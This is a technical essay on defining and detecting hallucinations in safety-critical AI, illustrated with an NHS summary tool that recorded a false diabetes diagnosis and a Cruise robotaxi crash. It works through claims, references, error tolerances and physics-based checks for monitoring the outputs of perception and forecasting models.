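# Defining and detecting hallucinations in safety-critical AI systems

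## What a hallucination is when other systems act on the output

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a false output that looks sound and comes with no warning. The word is most familiar from chatbots that invent quotations or court cases. The same kind of error occurs in AI components that locate pedestrians, forecast electricity demand or summarise medical records. Their output often goes straight to another program, or to a person with little time to check it.

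*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London who received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. His doctors' practice used Annie, a tool from the company Anima Health that proposes a summary and codes for each incoming document. Around the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, Annie produced an entry that left out the tonsillitis and listed chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, with drugs and doses. It gave the hospital's address as 456 Care Road, Health City. The practice had a human check, but according to an NHS representative, the member of staff who noticed the mistake got distracted while correcting it and saved the original version. The screening invitation presumably followed from that entry, and the error came to light when a nurse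 questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test.

Anyone who read the address would have known it was fake. The diabetes entry was harder to catch because it recorded a common illness with ordinary treatment, so anyone booking eye screenings from the file would have assumed the patient was diabetic.

### Where the word comes from

In computer vision around 2000, "hallucination" meant the useful process of adding plausible detail to a blurred picture, such as one of a face. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the later, pejorative sense to machine translation, where researchers applied it to translations unrelated to the source text. Work on automatic summaries widened it to any passage that the source document does not support, even if the passage is true. When language models began to answer questions without a source document, the word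 came to cover fluent text that is factually wrong.

The term "hallucination" also covers objects that a model describes but that are not in the picture, and actions by a multi-step model that do not fit its instructions, the record of earlier steps or the state of its surroundings. When such models work in a chain, a false value from one agent becomes the next agent's input. *Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making* (Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell, 2025) gives the example of a car whose model makes errors at several stages: it lists a petrol station that has closed, plans a route against the traffic, and detects pedestrians who are not there, which causes a wrong control action.

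The same sentence can be a hallucination in one of these senses and correct in another. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies factual question answering would call it correct. The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are also used inconsistently. In the usage that Liu and colleagues report, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one goes beyond what the source can confirm. Fraunhofer IKS's *LLM Hallucination Detection and Interpretability*, written from a safety-engineering standpoint, uses "extrinsic" for misreported source material and "intrinsic" for errors in the model's own knowledge or reasoning. A summary that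 misstates its source is therefore intrinsic in the first scheme and extrinsic in the second.

Some researchers would drop the word "hallucination". The computer scientist Mary Shaw objects that it treats software as a person and makes plain errors sound like quirks. One alternative is "confabulation", the clinical term for filling gaps in memory with invented detail and no intent to deceive. It fits an invented diagnosis fairly well, since nothing in that case resembles false perception, but is less suited to a phantom pedestrian. It also comes from the study of human minds, so it only partly answers Shaw's objection.

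### From sensor to action

In a system that acts on AI outputs, sensors or records feed a model, the model produces an output, a monitor (if there is one) checks it, and something happens in the world. A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows each step. A human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, based on the investigation that Cruise commissioned. The software had classified the event as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off again to pull over and dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

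A *claim* is one checkable statement in an AI output, with its quantity, place, time and value. Here the claim was that the car had just been hit in the side. The *ground truth* is the actual state of the world: the woman was under the car. No system has direct access to the ground truth. It can only judge a claim against *references*, which are physical laws, sensor readings or records, each with its own uncertainty. The car's lidar, which measures distance with laser light, was a poor reference at that moment because the vehicle's own body blocked much of its view. A wide-angle camera on the left side was a better reference because it showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

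The *monitor* is the component that checks the AI's outputs while the system runs. In Koopman's timeline, nothing checks the side-impact claim before the car moves again. A later check did help. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, a front wheel began to spin, and 5.8 seconds after the impact the wheel slip triggered a degraded mode that brought the car gradually to a stop. Without this check, the dragging might have gone on for up to 100 feet. But it responded several seconds late, to the effect of the false claim, and the software still had not recognised that a person was under the car.

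A *fallback* is the simpler controller, safe state or human procedure that takes over when the system rejects the AI's output. Pulling over was supposed to be the safe response to a collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software either pulled the car out of traffic or kept it stationary, depending partly on where the impact had occurred. The false claim therefore triggered the wrong one of these two responses. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving by then.

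The same terms apply to the London case. The claim was the diagnosis, the references were the patient's other medical records, the monitor was a member of staff, and the fallback was a corrected summary that nobody saved.

A monitor also has to look at more than whether an output makes sense. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives the example of a warehouse robot with the instruction to move to a pallet. (Or runs a company, STATE16, and wrote the review under its name.) An outdated map, or a pallet hidden from view, makes the aisle look clear. The instruction is harmless, so a filter for harmful instructions passes it. The motor controller accepts the speed command because it treats the map as valid. What is missing is a test of whether the evidence supports the move, and for a robot travelling at speed $v$ a simple version compares the reliable clearance with the stopping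 distance:

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + d_{\text{margin}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the delay between perception and control, $a$ the available braking and $d_{\text{margin}}$ a safety margin. At 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 s, braking of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, the robot needs 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 m. If the hidden pallet leaves only 0.8 m of clearance that the robot can rely on, the monitor should block or change the command, even if it looks sensible. Without that test, the result is what Or calls a silent failure, in which no program crashes and the model's confidence stays high while the robot moves based on a false picture of the aisle. Fraunhofer IKS considers wrong answers given with high confidence particularly dangerous in critical settings.

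### Noise, faults, forecast errors and bad decisions

Many errors in such a chain are not hallucinations and need different fixes. One is *sensor noise*, the random scatter in any instrument's readings. If a truck is 50 metres away, a radar that measures 49.8 metres and then 50.3 is working properly, and a designer who knows the size of the scatter can allow for it.

A *sensor fault* is a wrong reading from a broken or badly calibrated instrument. In England, some laboratory machines gave biased results for HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, and NHS England estimated that at least 55,000 people would need a new test. Doctors had already told some of them that they had type 2 diabetes. This message was much like the one in the London patient's file, but it came from a measuring instrument. An AI model can also faithfully turn a biased reading into a false claim. To catch that error, a monitor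 would need a reference independent of the instrument. Retraining the model would not help. In the Cruise crash, by contrast, investigators identified no hardware or software failure. Koopman takes this as a reason to look beyond broken parts to what a system cannot do even when it works as built.

*Forecast error* is the gap between a prediction and what later happens. Suppose a model gives a 70 per cent chance that a wind farm will produce more than 100 megawatts tomorrow, and the farm produces 80. That miss does not refute the forecast, because only a long run of similar forecasts can show whether 70 per cent was right. But if the model predicts, without a probability, that the farm will produce 300 megawatts when its turbines cannot exceed 200, the claim is a hallucination as soon as the model issues it. Liu and colleagues likewise distinguish "X is true" from "X is likely true", and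 their definition covers the second only when it carries a probability that evidence could contradict.

The remaining case is a *bad decision on correct information*. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied car from the robotaxi company Waymo reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The claim about the water was correct, so a monitor that only compared claims with references would have passed it. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from places and weather where such floods are likely.

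Hallucinations and planning errors can be hard to tell apart from outside the system. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers Waymo cars that drove into motorway construction zones. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise signs for closed ramps. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones, which Waymo says happened because they prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. A missed sign is an omission, and it becomes a hallucination once the system passes on the claim that the lane is open. If the software recognises the zone but gives it the wrong priority, that is a planning error. Waymo's software update changed both recognition and priorities.

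Definitions differ on whether planning errors count as hallucinations. Chakraborty and colleagues include any plausible output that breaks a constraint, departs from desired behaviour or is irrelevant to the task, which would include the flood example. Liu and colleagues exclude planning errors. The broad definition has some merit, since a person in the road is in the same danger whichever component failed, and a check on the proposed action can catch both kinds of error. But the narrow definition is more useful for building a monitor, because testing "the road is flooded" requires a water measurement, while testing "drive on" requires a rule about floods.

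### Why average accuracy does not settle safety

Suppose a perception model reports ten times a second whether the lane ahead is clear, and 99.9 per cent of its reports are right. That leaves 36 false reports an hour. If they are isolated, each lasts a tenth of a second, and a filter that waits for several matching reports removes nearly all of them. With the same average accuracy, all 36 could instead come in a row, and the car would then have false information about the lane for 3.6 seconds, in which it travels 54 metres at 15 m/s.

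Averages also obscure errors that occur in rare conditions. Cruise estimated that its collision detector could contribute to a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. That rate is tiny per mile, but the recall covered 950 driving systems. If each drove 50,000 miles a year (an assumed figure), the fleet could have between one such collision every two years and nearly five a year. Miles are arguably the wrong unit, because the detector's output matters only after a collision, and the recall concerned collisions with a pedestrian low on the ground in front of the car. Millions of miles without a collision reveal very little about how often the software handles that situation correctly.

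The harm a hallucination causes depends partly on who or what acts on it, so a count of wrong words is not enough to assess it. AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the medical note, are one example. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a scribe that replaced a prescribed drug with another of similar name. In a note of several hundred words, that is one wrong word, the same as a misspelt street, but a pharmacist may act on the drug name. A hallucination rate therefore needs an assessment of harm beside it, and *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025) pairs the two for medical summaries. The risk also depends on who can notice the error. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) grew out of patients' reports of errors in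 their records, but patients cannot catch errors in notes they never read.

### Three classes of hallucination

For a monitor, the practical distinction is what the comparison with a reference turns up:

- **Out of bounds:** a tracking system reports that a lorry went from 10 to 40 metres per second in a tenth of a second, which no lorry can do.
- **Contradictory:** a car's software reports a side impact while its own camera shows a person's legs sticking out from under the car.
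- **Unsupported:** a summary lists type 2 diabetes, and no letter, test or prescription in the patient's file mentions it.

The unsupported class is the contested one, because an unsupported claim may be true. Liu and colleagues mark a claim that nobody can evaluate as unknown and do not automatically count it as a hallucination. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but an unsupported diagnosis in a medical record can start a course of treatment. A designer may therefore require support there and treat its absence as a failure, while accepting unconfirmed claims where little depends on them. Before a monitor can enforce these rules, the designer has to decide for each claim whether it needs support and how large a disagreement counts as a contradiction.

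## Writing the definition: claims, references and tolerances

"The AI must not hallucinate" is too vague to test. Suppose a perception model reports that the nearest car is 16 metres away when it is 14.5 metres away. One engineer may call that a hallucination and another an ordinary error, and the requirement gives no basis for deciding between them. A testable requirement specifies six things in advance: which claims the output contains, which reference applies to each, what information was available to the model, which source takes precedence when sources conflict, how large an error is acceptable, and when a claim counts as true, false or unknown.

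### A definition with named parts

Liu and colleagues supply most of these parts. Their *reference world* is $W = (S, H, R)$, where $S$ is the set of possible states of the world, $H$ the set of possible histories (instructions, dialogue, logs) and $R$ the rules that determine which combinations are admissible. A simulator, a database or a single document can serve as a reference world. The *view function* $V(W, x)$ picks out the part of that world that the model has in front of it for an input $x$. The *conflict policy* $P$ fixes which source wins when two disagree. Finally, the *truth function* $T_{W,P}(x, c)$ gives each claim $c$ the value true, false or unknown. If $C(y)$ is the set of claims in an output $y$, then

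$$y \text{ hallucinates} \iff \exists\, c \in C(y) : T_{W,P}(x, c) = \text{false}$$

One false claim is enough, however many true ones surround it.

In one of their examples, a software agent is told to click "Submit" on a payment form. The page has only two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", but the agent says it will click Submit. The reference world is the page's code, all of which the agent can see, and the policy is that the page overrides the instruction. The claim that a Submit button exists is therefore false. Without that policy, the agent could be said to have trusted a legitimate source, because the instruction implied that the button existed.

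The definition lacks a tolerance, which numerical outputs need. A claim that a button exists is either true or false, but every estimate of a distance has some error. An engineer therefore has to set a limit $\varepsilon$ and call a claimed value $v$ false only when it differs from the true value $v^*$ by more than $\varepsilon$. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) does this for power grids, with a separate limit for each kind of quantity.

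### Listing the claims and naming their references

An object detector may report the type, size, position, speed and heading of everything around a car, but not all of these need the same scrutiny. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) argues that avoiding a collision requires only the distance to each obstacle, within a bounded error, and the line on the road that the car cannot cross without hitting it. Whether the obstacle is a lorry or a wall makes no difference to that task, but the label does matter when the system uses it to choose a response, as the Cruise software did. A practical way to build the list of claims is to start from each hazardous action and write down those that would make the system take it.

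Each claim then needs a reference that someone can consult, rather than "the real world". Liu and colleagues recommend a bounded source with a version, such as a dated snapshot of an encyclopaedia or a particular edition of clinical guidelines. For a medical summary, it could be the patient's letters, prescriptions and test results up to a stated date. Calling a claim "true" then means that it agrees with that source. If the source is wrong, as the biased HbA1c machines were, a claim can agree with it and still be false.

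The entry for a reference should therefore include its uncertainty and the conditions in which it works. Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb for lidar is that haze cuts its effective range to a tenth of the clear-air value, and dense fog to a hundredth. A unit that reaches 75 metres on a clear day would reach 7.5 metres in haze, so it could not confirm anything about a car 15 metres away.

### What the model could see, and which source wins

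A model can still hallucinate when it lacks the relevant information. If a model is asked from memory who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and names Haruki Murakami, it has made a false claim, because the winner was Jon Fosse. The view function helps identify the remedy. Better retrieval or another sensor may help if the evidence was missing from the view, but a model that misread evidence in its view needs a different fix.

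*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested this by placing language models in worlds whose full state is available to a program: small grid worlds, chess positions and a computer's file system. GPT-5.5, the best model overall in the grid worlds, was wrong on 0.4 per cent of questions about things directly visible and on 25.3 per cent of those that required it to work out the consequences of an action. It also answered 1.1 per cent of questions wrongly when the scene came as a structured list, compared with 3.1 per cent when the same scene came as a grid of text characters. The much weaker GPT-4o-mini answered 18.8 and 39.5 per cent wrongly in those two formats. A requirement should therefore fix the format and resolution of the input as well as its content, and mark which claims are read directly from the input and which are inferred.

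Some of the grid worlds also contained notice-boards that contradicted what the model had observed. The stated policy was that direct observation should take precedence, but the models tended to follow the notices. Choosing a sensible policy for such conflicts therefore does not ensure that a model will follow it.

Liu and colleagues concede that such policies can be subjective. The choice is less arbitrary in a safety-critical system, because designers can compare the harm each mistake would do. If lidar puts an obstacle at 12 metres and radar puts it at 20, wrongly relying on the lidar will make the car brake unnecessarily, while wrongly relying on the radar may make it crash. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) builds this preference into the controller, which computes the set of states consistent with the observations and acts on the riskiest ones. A hospital could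 adopt a similar rule for allergies, so that one record of a reaction to penicillin outweighs several letters that do not mention it.

### Claims that nobody can confirm

The value "unknown" is the most disputed part of the definition. Liu and colleagues imagine a question about the capital of Freedonia, a country invented for a Marx Brothers film. According to a document given to the model, the country is fictional and has no capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt and that Freedonia has two million people. The claim about the capital is false. The claim about the population is unknown because no document settles it, so it does not count as a hallucination.

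Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) used the stricter definition from work on summaries, which counts every unsupported passage as a hallucination, in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. Annotators examined 500 BBC articles, each with four machine-written summaries and one by a journalist. More than 70 per cent of the single-sentence summaries contained hallucinations. Most of these hallucinations added information that was not in the article, and over 90 per cent of the additions were wrong.

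Given those numbers, missing support is a strong sign of error. Support is easier to check than truth, because an assessor needs only the document. The stricter rule also requires evidence for each claim, which suits a medical record.

The case for the narrower definition is that missing evidence does not make a claim false. If every unknown claim counted as a hallucination, the measured rate would rise whenever the reference had gaps, even if the model had made no mistake. Some additions are correct and useful. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, one model correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never gave the year, and they accept factual additions. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also notes that true additions could improve summaries. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025)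 says that whether additions are acceptable depends on the task, since a translation should add nothing while a conversation may need additions.

The 90 per cent figure is weak evidence about current models, because it describes models from 2020, and even among those, the ones with more pretraining had a higher share of true additions. But even a much lower figure would not make unsupported additions safe to rely on. If only one unsupported drug dose in ten were wrong, a pharmacist still could not dispense on the basis of an unsupported entry.

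False claims and unsupported claims should be counted separately because they call for different work. Many false claims suggest a problem with the model or its inputs, while many unsupported ones may only mean that the reference covers too little. The system should not take a dangerous action on the basis of either kind.

This rule has to apply to actions. Suppose a car's camera model reports a pedestrian, and the lidar can neither confirm nor refute it. A monitor that deletes unsupported claims would delete the pedestrian report, and the car would drive on. The dangerous action here is to keep going at full speed, so the claim that the lane is clear needs support.

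The two camps also disagree less than they seem to. In the file-system tasks of HalluWorld, Liu and colleagues count a definite answer on insufficient evidence as a separate failure, "uncertainty overclaim", and 107 of the 529 questions test for it. Even if the truth of the answer is unknown, stating it flatly implies that the evidence settles it, and that implication is false. A requirement can use this by making the model name the record behind each statement. "Type 2 diabetes, according to the clinic letter of 3 May" is false if no such letter exists, whether or not the patient has diabetes.

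### Deriving a tolerance from harm

For numbers, the tolerance decides most verdicts, and it should come from the harm that an error can do. Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². By the stopping-distance formula used for the warehouse robot, braking alone takes 10 metres. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, assume 0.3 seconds between an automated car's sensors and its brakes, which adds 3 metres. If the car starts to brake when the reported range falls to 15 metres, the largest safe overestimate is

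$$\varepsilon_{\text{over}} = d_{\text{plan}} - \left(v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}\right) = 15 - (3 + 10) = 2 \text{ m}$$

With an overestimate of 2 metres, the car stops as it touches the obstacle. With 3 metres, it hits the obstacle at $\sqrt{2 \times 5 \times 1} \approx 3.2$ m/s, and with 5 metres, at 5.5 m/s, or about 20 km/h. The seriousness of such a collision depends on the likely injuries. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) calls a perception error severe if it can cause a collision in one of the two highest injury classes of ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles.

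The 2 metres hold only under these conditions. At 11 m/s the car needs 15.4 metres to stop, so no margin is left even with perfect perception. There is also no margin at 10 m/s if a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², because the car then needs 15.5 metres. The requirement must therefore state the speed and road conditions it assumes, or make the planning distance grow with the stopping distance.

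Part of the margin also has to cover the distance the car travels between estimates. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) models a car that receives $f$ distance estimates per second and brakes when one falls below a threshold. At speed $v$, the car travels $v/f$ between estimates. At 10 m/s and 20 estimates per second, that is half a metre, so the car may start to brake up to half a metre late even if every estimate is exact.

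If the car underestimates the distance to the obstacle by 5 metres, it stops 7 metres short of it instead of 2. Bansal and colleagues conclude that overestimates need a strict bound, whereas underestimates reduce performance without endangering direct collision avoidance. *USC* (2022) applies the same idea to object detectors, formally requiring their predicted boxes to cover the real objects completely so that the planner never overestimates their distance. Because a box as wide as the street would also meet this requirement, *USC* keeps the usual accuracy measures alongside it.

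Needless braking can also cause harm. *MTBF Model for AVs* notes that a driver close behind may not be able to react when the car in front brakes for nothing. The duration of an error matters too. Kaul and colleagues describe a phantom object that one tracker maintained for 19 seconds. The braking it required never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but the unnecessary loss of speed added up to 7.2 m/s, about 26 km/h. In the same tests, the tracker with fewer phantom cars (36,239 against 40,172) caused about 50% more unnecessary braking because its phantoms lasted longer. The tolerance for underestimates can therefore be wider than the one for overestimates, but the definition should still set one, and it should limit how long an error lasts.

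A generic threshold would not capture all this. Kaul and colleagues matched detections to real objects with a fixed limit of 2 metres, a common choice in benchmarks. They point out that an object 2.1 metres out of place then counts as missed, although a planner could cope with the error. Across their tests, between 65 and 93 per cent of errors fell below the levels they consider critical. Many of the rest were also harmless, since about 90 per cent of the apparently critical missed cars on one dataset were not in the vehicle's path. Sideways errors need their own limit. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) treats a sideways error of about 1 metre as critical because it can put an object in the wrong lane.

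The calculation above covers a single stop. When a car steers continuously, each error changes its position and therefore the next image, so small errors can build up. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* describes a method for this case, the *perception contract*. Engineers first define the states that must stay safe, for example all positions within the lane. They then use data to construct an error bound wide enough to contain the perception module's actual errors, and prove that the controller keeps the system within the safe states for any error inside that bound. This gives a tolerance for the whole loop of perception and control. Researchers have applied the method to camera-based lane keeping and automated landing.

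### What perception errors do at a junction

Few studies have measured how different errors lead to harm. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) simulated an automated car crossing a one-way street without traffic lights. The car looks for a gap between five other cars, which have right of way and approach at up to 54 km/h. The researchers altered the information passing from the perception module to the controller, so the results do not depend on any particular sensor. Of the 18,356 simulations they ran, 8,695 had only ordinary sensor uncertainty, as a baseline, and 9,661 added one of six types of error.

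Overall, the injected errors multiplied the odds of a collision (runs with a collision divided by runs without) by 3.09, from a baseline of about 1 in 100. The average minimum distance to the nearest car fell from 8.62 to 7.02 metres.

| Injected error | What the controller received | Odds of collision, relative to baseline | Loss of minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One real car absent | 5.20 | 1.42 m |
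| Blind region | No cars within a sector 40° to 60° wide | 4.92 | 1.85 m |
| Angular drift | Positions rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.52 | 1.72 m |
| Phantom | A car that does not exist | 2.23 | 1.60 m |
| Latency | Information 0.29 or 0.58 s late | 1.81 | 1.11 m |
| Linear drift | Distances scaled by a random factor | 1.46 (not significant) | 1.52 m |

Linear drift reduced distance more than missed detection did, but it did not significantly increase collisions. Nascimento and colleagues suggest that their single scenario was demanding enough to erode the safety margin but not to cause crashes, and that the same drift could become critical in tighter traffic. The test design also helps explain the result. Linear drift had only one configuration, and thus about 500 runs, so the estimate is imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio is 0.68 to 2.74, so the odds of a collision could have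 nearly tripled. Each run also multiplied the distances of all cars by the same random factor between 0 and 2, so the traffic looked too close in some runs and too far away in others, and the published average combines the two.

The distance figures may also be unreliable. In half of the test conditions, the simulator decided at random, once at the start of each run, whether the error would occur, with a probability of 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 per cent. With equal numbers of runs at each level, only about 18 per cent of those runs contained an error. Yet the average minimum distance across all these runs was 1.73 metres below the baseline. If the errors alone caused this, the affected runs must have lost about 9.5 metres on average, which is more than the 8.62 metres available. Something else must have differed between the baseline and the other runs, and it may account for part of the loss attributed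 to linear drift. The collision results look more reliable, since the odds of a collision did not differ significantly from the baseline at probabilities of 1 and 5 per cent and were 8.5 times as high at 50 per cent.

The collision results also support asymmetric tolerances. A rotation of 25° to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, while no rotation to the left changed them significantly. Nascimento and colleagues attribute the difference to the layout of the junction and the direction of traffic. The effect sizes are therefore specific to one junction and one simple controller, and a designer would have to measure them again for other situations.

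### Missing objects and old information

Nascimento and colleagues define a hallucination as a perception without a corresponding stimulus that seems as real as a genuine one. A phantom car fits this definition exactly. A missed car is the reverse, a stimulus without a perception, and late information describes a real but earlier state of the junction. The researchers still include missed cars and late information because they classify errors by their effect on the controller, which receives false information about the junction in all three cases.

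That choice is defensible if the requirement makes the implied claims explicit. When a controller treats a list of objects as complete, the list also implies that the area contains nothing else, and a missing car makes that claim false. In text, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly counts the omission of crucial details as a contradiction of the source. But if the list covers only what the sensors could observe, a car hidden behind a parked van does not make it false. The correct entry for the hidden area is "not observed", and the error occurs if the controller treats this as "empty".

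Whether a claim based on old information is true depends on the time it refers to. "The car was 30 metres from the junction at 12:00:00.0" may be true and stay true. As a statement about the car's position 0.58 seconds later, it is wrong by 8.7 metres if the car travels at 54 km/h. In the simulations, a delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect on collisions, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a collision. Language models make the same kind of mistake. The largest group of questions in HalluWorld's file-system tasks (187 of 529) tests whether a model relies on an outdated value when a newer one is on the screen.

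One broad label can hide the fact that different errors need different remedies. A faster computer may fix latency but will not reveal a missed car, and a monitor that checks only the objects on a list cannot detect that one is missing. A requirement can count all these errors as hallucinations and still record each type separately. It should also limit how long an omission can last. In the simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), how long a car went undetected at a time affected collisions much more than how often the system detected it overall.

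### A complete requirement for one output

We can now fully specify the car's range report in the braking example. Half a metre of the 2-metre margin covers the interval between reports, and another half metre is the gap that should remain when the car has stopped. This leaves a tolerance of 1 metre for overestimates. The 5-metre tolerance for underestimates and the lidar uncertainty of 0.2 metres are assumed values.

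| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Speed up to 10 m/s; braking of at least 5 m/s²; total reaction time up to 0.3 s; 20 reports per second; braking starts at a reported range of 15 m |
| Claim | "At time $t$, the nearest obstacle in the lane is $d$ metres from the front bumper, and nothing in the lane is nearer" |
| Reference | Lidar range at time $t$, accurate to ±0.2 m, valid only when its effective range exceeds 40 m |
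| View | Front camera at full resolution; the model marks hidden parts of the lane as "not observed" |
| Conflict policy | If lidar and radar disagree, the nearer reading becomes the reference |
| Tolerance | At most 1 m too far and at most 5 m too near |
| Time limit | The controller receives the report within 0.1 s of $t$ |
| True | The report is on time, the lane is fully observed, and the residual (reported minus reference range) lies between −4.8 and +0.8 m |
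| False | The residual is below −5.2 or above +1.2 m |
| Unknown | Every other case, including a late report or no valid reference |
| Permitted action | The car may keep its speed only on a "true" verdict that leaves it room to stop; it logs false and unknown verdicts separately |

The narrow bands between "true" and "false" come from the lidar's uncertainty. With a residual of 1 metre, the real error could be between 0.8 and 1.2 metres, so the reference cannot show whether the claim is within tolerance.

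The two engineers can now settle their disagreement. A report of 16 metres against a lidar reading of 14.5 has a residual of 1.5 metres and is false. A report of 15.5 metres would be unknown, and one of 15 metres would be true. If fog shortens the lidar's range, all three reports become unknown and the car has to slow down. If the model reports an empty lane out to 40 metres while a car stands at 14.5, the residual is at least 25.5 metres, so the report is false and the definition needs no special rule for omissions.

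## Establishing ground truth from physical constraints and independent sensors

The requirement for the car's range report uses a lidar reading as its reference, on the assumption that the reading is accurate to 0.2 metres. But many claims cannot be measured directly, and instruments can be wrong. In these cases, an engineer has to build a reference from physical laws, which limit the values that can occur together, and from sensors that do not depend on the AI.

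### What physical laws can rule out

In a waterworks basin with one inlet and two outlets, an AI model might estimate the inflow from the pump's speed and power, while ordinary meters measure the two outflows. The table lists, from weakest to strongest, the constraints that could apply to such an estimate or to an estimate of a moving object's position. The limits are illustrative.

| Constraint | Example | What it catches | What passes |
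|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed range | The pump delivers between 0 and 150 m³/h | A negative flow; a value of 1,667 because the model used litres per minute | Any false value between 0 and 150 |
| Rate of change | The flow changes by at most 5 m³/h per minute | A jump from 100 to 130 m³/h within a minute | A slow drift; a frozen value |
| Envelope by season or operating mode | With the pump on standby, the flow stays below 10 m³/h | 100 m³/h during standby | A false value that is normal for that mode |
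| Conservation of mass or energy | Inflow equals total outflow plus any change in storage | An inflow well above what leaves the basin | Errors within the meters' scatter; errors that cancel out |
| Equations of motion | Distance travelled equals speed multiplied by time | A car at a steady 10 m/s that appears to move 3 metres in 0.1 s | Correct motion with every position 5 metres out |
| Full simulation | A hydraulic model predicts the flow from pump speed, valve settings and pressures | An inflow that fits the balance but not the pump | Errors smaller than the model's own; conditions that it does not cover |

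Fixed ranges and rate limits need only the claims and a clock, so there is little reason to omit them. A rate limit must compare each claim with the last one that passed. If it uses the previous claim instead, a jump from 100 to 130 raises one alarm, but a second claim of 130 passes because the value hasn't changed. A frozen output needs a separate rule, such as minimum scatter over ten minutes, because a real flow is never perfectly steady.

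Envelopes can be much tighter than the equipment's physical limits. Bahi and Masrur compare each claim about solar output with the highest value in their training data for the same month and quarter-hour, so a claim of midday output at dusk fails even though the panels could produce that much at noon. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from nine government agencies on AI in industrial control, recommends safe operating bounds for devices and adds that operators can move from fixed set-points to anomaly detection as their processes mature. But an envelope built from past data will also reject a true value that sets a new record, so an alarm from it is weaker evidence of an error than a claim that exceeds what the equipment can physically do.

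A simulation can test more than any of the simpler constraints, but it can also be wrong. *Flow Fusion* (Sjulstad, Monteiro and Grimstad, 2024) describes an oil field on the Norwegian continental shelf where a physics-based simulation estimates the flow from each well. During three periods between 28 April and 8 May 2021, the simulation estimated zero flow from one well while the well was open and producing. In November 2022, its estimate for another well was wrong because the operating conditions were outside the region it modelled. A monitor should therefore treat a simulation's output as another estimate with its own error, because either the simulation or the AI may be wrong when they disagree.

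### Residuals and the chi-square test

Suppose the AI at the waterworks estimates the inflow at 104.0 m³/h, with a standard deviation (the typical size of its random error) of 0.8. The outflow meters read 60.2 and 39.6, with standard deviations of 0.5 each, and the level in the basin is steady. A *residual* is the difference between a claim and the value that a reference implies:

$$r = 104.0 - (60.2 + 39.6) = 4.2 \text{ m}^3/\text{h}$$

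Random errors alone would keep the residual from being exactly zero. If the errors are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up:

$$\sigma_r^2 = 0.8^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 1.14, \qquad \sigma_r \approx 1.07$$

The *chi-square statistic* is the squared residual divided by its variance:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{r^2}{\sigma_r^2} = \frac{17.64}{1.14} \approx 15.5$$

If all three values contain only normally distributed random errors, the statistic exceeds 6.63 in 1 per cent of checks and reaches 15.5 in about one check in 12,000. For a plant with several balances, the statistic is $\mathbf{r}^T V^{-1}\mathbf{r}$, where $\mathbf{r}$ is the vector of residuals and $V$ is its covariance matrix. The limit rises with the number of independent balances.

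The three values clearly conflict, but the test does not show which of them is wrong. An outflow meter that reads 4.2 m³/h too low would produce the same residual as a false AI estimate, and so would a leak. If the basin has a surface area of 100 m², a water level rise of 4.2 centimetres an hour would also account for the whole difference, so the conclusion depends on the level sensor as well.

The usual way to look for the culprit is *data reconciliation*. It adjusts all the values until the balance holds, and chooses the adjustments that are smallest relative to each value's uncertainty:

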